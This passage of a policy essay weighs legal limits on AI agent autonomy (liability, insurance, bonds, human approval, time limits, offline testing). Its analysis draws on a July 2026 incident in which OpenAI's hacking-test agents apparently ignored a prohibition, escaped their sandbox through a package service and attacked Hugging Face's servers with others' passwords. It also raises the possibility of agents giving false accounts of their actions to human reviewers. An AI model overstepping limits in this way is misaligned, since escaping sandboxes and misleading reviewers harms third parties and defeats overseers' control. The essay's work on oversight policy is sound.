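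The chief executive's promise resembles a proposal in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a war, but think a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". This partly answers Sparrow's worry about treating officers unfairly, because the person has volunteered. Legislators could similarly require a named executive to sign for each dangerous test. Anyone who had to sign for OpenAI's restart on 7 July would have had a strong reason to ask what happened in May and June. Signing would not make a careful executive guilty, but victims would have someone who had to explain what happened.

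Strict liability can compensate victims without a ban on autonomous systems. Supporters of legal limits on autonomy must then argue that it is bad to have no one to blame, and Danaher denies that this is always so. He describes three ways people cope with tragic choices: they persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic, they hand it to somebody else, or they make it and live with the consequences. A law requiring human approval of every grave decision would rule out handing the choice to a machine, so an exhausted doctor would have to confirm which patient gets the last ventilator. This is a real drawback of some limits, though Danaher claims only that gaps are sometimes welcome.

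In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Champagne (2025) replies to Peter Königs, who doubts that responsibility gaps are worth worrying about. Champagne argues that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is. He may be right that every gap is bad in one respect, but people often accept something bad for the sake of something better, as with the vehicle lost on Mars.

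Champagne also argues that society must pressure developers before they release an autonomous robot, because afterwards they can truthfully say they did not cause its decisions. He means a robot so independent that it makes no difference who built it. Present agents are not that independent. ChatGPT's usual software and instructions seem to restrain OpenAI's models a great deal, so developers still have a lot of influence over what their agents do, and the prospect of paying for harm can affect how they use that influence.

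The responsibility gap adds little to the case for legal limits on autonomy. A liability gap can strengthen that case considerably, because a developer that expects never to pay damages for a harm has less reason to prevent it, so its agents are likely to be more dangerous.

### Harms too large to pay for

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that safety rules set in advance work better than liability when companies could not pay for all the harm they might cause, or might escape a lawsuit. Liability works better when companies know more than officials about the risks, and it can be cheaper to run because courts have to act only when something goes wrong.

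Suppose an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss is 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion. A safeguard that would remove the risk costs $200 million, so society would gain $800 million on average if the developer bought it. But if the developer is worth $50 billion, it cannot lose more than that, however strict the law is. It expects to pay 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million, so it saves $150 million on average by skipping the safeguard. A rule requiring the safeguard would solve this problem.

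Liability alone would make the safeguard worthwhile only if the developer could pay at least $200 billion in damages, since 0.001 × $200 billion = $200 million. If victims had only a 50% chance of winning their case, the developer would need to be able to pay $400 billion.

Even the largest developers might fail this test. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi. If it could pay only that much, its expected payment would be $131 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. CBS News reported that investors were expected to value the company at more than $1 trillion, and a company that could pay that much would buy the safeguard. But market value depends heavily on future profits, and much of it would probably vanish after a catastrophe. Victims might also have to compete with suppliers for the company's money, because Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing.

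Shavell's argument is strongest for catastrophes. It justifies little regulation of harms like the one at Hugging Face, because OpenAI could easily pay for them, but it does apply to operators who have few assets or whom victims cannot trace. However, an operator who hides from lawsuits would probably ignore a cap too, so officials would do better to impose one on the company that hosts the model.

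Shavell's points in favour of liability also matter here. Developers know much more than officials about what their agents can do, and nobody knows whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent or 0.001 per cent. A badly chosen cap could restrict thousands of harmless agents and miss the dangerous one. Still, a power to recall a model could not replace a cap if the catastrophe was over before anyone read the first alert.

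### Insurance and deposits

Compulsory insurance could, in theory, limit autonomy as a legal cap would. An insurer that covered the full $1 trillion would charge the developer about $1 billion without the $200 million safeguard and much less with it, so the developer would buy the safeguard. The insurer might also refuse to cover an agent with unrestricted internet access. A policy that covered only $10 billion would change little, because the insurer would expect to pay $10 million and could not offer a discount large enough to pay for the safeguard.

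Full cover does not seem to be available. Anthropic has warned investors that it doubts the insurance industry could cover a catastrophe. It also said that it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, which is 0.03 per cent of $1 trillion. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money instead, which would help to pay ordinary claims but would not let the company pay more than it owns.

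Econofact explains that insurers hesitate to cover large AI losses partly because they have too little reliable data to predict them. Many are also withdrawing coverage for ordinary AI risks. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general business policies across 49 states, according to a count cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some specialist policies cover AI, but certain ones exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could include almost any agent that runs on a large neural network.

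If legislators made full insurance compulsory and nobody sold it, the requirement would amount to a ban. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that private insurers cannot absorb. The model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which American nuclear operators buy private insurance, share the cost of larger accidents and have a limit on their total liability. A backstop like this would help victims, but the limit on liability would leave developers with the same weak incentive as before, unless the government also set safety conditions. CSIS also proposes that governments license independent organizations to check AI systems, and that scheme could provide such conditions.

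Legislators could instead require a bond, a deposit that the developer loses if its agent does harm. American coal companies post bonds to make sure they restore the land after mining. Restoring land has a fairly predictable cost, whereas the developer in the example would need a bond of $200 billion, four times its total worth.

Another approach is to charge developers more for small harms that could easily have been catastrophes. Gabriel Weil, who also proposed strict liability for developing advanced AI, suggested in 2024 that courts do this through punitive damages. If a near miss has a 10 per cent chance of happening, punitive damages of $10 billion would have an expected cost of $1 billion, and a developer worth $50 billion could pay them. American courts would probably have to change their approach first, because they usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct.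 The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional, so a victim with $1 million in losses could seldom win more than about $9 million in punitive damages.

Since neither insurance nor damages can yet deal with the largest harms, the economic case for some rules that apply before harm occurs is fairly strong. It does not show that those rules should limit autonomy, because a rule could require monitoring or better security instead.

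### What five limits would have done in July 2026

The table compares five possible limits on autonomy by their likely effect on the Hugging Face breach.

| Limit | Likely effect in July 2026 | Status in November 2026 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of irreversible acts | Could have stopped the attack if agents could not bypass the check | Law for some automated decisions in Europe | Staff time and delay |
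| A 24-hour limit on each agent | Would have slowed the attack but might not have stopped it | No known law or bill | Long jobs fail or have to restart |
| No internet access in hacking tests, even indirectly | Would have prevented the attack | California seeks secure test environments in court | Preparation, and less realistic tests |
| Licences by autonomy level | Would have helped only if they covered internal tests | Law for self-driving cars in Britain | Delay, and an advantage for large companies |
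| A halt to self-improvement | Probably none | Eight states seek it in court, with an exception | Lost research and revenue |

**A halt to self-improvement** is the limit least relevant to the breach, because OpenAI was measuring hacking skill, not using agents to build a better model. A halt to all new models, which Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups want, might have prevented the attack if it had begun before OpenAI trained the research model that most of the agents ran on. The best reason to halt self-improvement is the risk of future harm. CBS News reports Anthropic's warning that models which help to build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them.

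Legal limits on autonomy would have very serious drawbacks. In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, self-improvement is the company's core business plan, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. If that is right, an order against a few American developers could move the work to competitors it does not cover.

Licences would require a developer to get permission before using an agent above a certain level of autonomy. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a similar system for self-driving cars, and Florida wants outside approval of OpenAI's new models. Interface's five levels would determine who is liable, not who may operate an agent. A licence required only before release would not have applied to OpenAI's test.

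Officials would also struggle to assign autonomy levels. The same model can be a chatbot in one program and a multi-step agent in another, so officials would have to license each combination of model, software and permissions. A large company could afford the paperwork more easily than a start-up.

A 24-hour time limit would have stopped the earliest agents before any agent ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, since the test began on 7 July and those commands did not start until 11 July. But later agents could have read what the earlier ones had left on the message board and continued their work. To prevent this, OpenAI would also have had to delete everything the agents had shared. The limit might still have helped without that step, since the attack weakened when its main coordinators stopped running. However, it would also interrupt useful work, such as a long scientific calculation,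 even when that work posed no danger.

European Union law already limits what computers can decide without human approval. Since 2018, its data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people, with exceptions such as explicit consent. That law does not cover an agent that breaks into a server. A broader rule could require approval before an agent does anything it cannot undo.

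OpenAI's agents had already ignored a plain prohibition, so an instruction to ask first would probably not have stopped them. Separate software would have had to block the act until a person approved it. A rule limited to irreversible acts might also have missed the early stages of the attack, because logging in with someone else's password may change nothing permanently. A rule that required approval to use any password OpenAI had not supplied would have applied much earlier.

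Too many requests would make human approval meaningless. If 20,000 agents each asked ten times and every request took a minute to read, reviewers would need more than 3,300 hours, and many would start to approve requests without reading them. Approval should therefore apply only to rare and dangerous acts. Reviewers may also depend on the agent's description of its planned action, which may be false. Sparrow noticed a similar problem with fighter pilots, who make the final decision to fire but rely on a computer to identify enemies.

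Sparrow expected rules requiring human approval to work only for a time. He thought machines would eventually act faster than people could decide, and that once one country removed human oversight, others would have a strong incentive to follow. Companies face similar pressure, because customers may prefer an agent that does not stop to ask. This is a reason to require human approval by law instead of leaving it to each developer, though a national law cannot remove the pressure from abroad.

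Keeping hacking tests off the internet would have prevented the attack with the smallest downside of the five. Before the test, OpenAI could have copied the software packages its agents needed. The company would have learned less about how the agents behave online, but the test was meant to measure whether they could exploit a known flaw in a program, which does not require the internet.

A rule that only prohibited direct internet access would not have stopped the agents, because they got out through the package service. Anthropic's test machines were also online without the testers' knowledge. An effective rule would therefore require someone outside the test team to look for indirect routes out and try them before each run.
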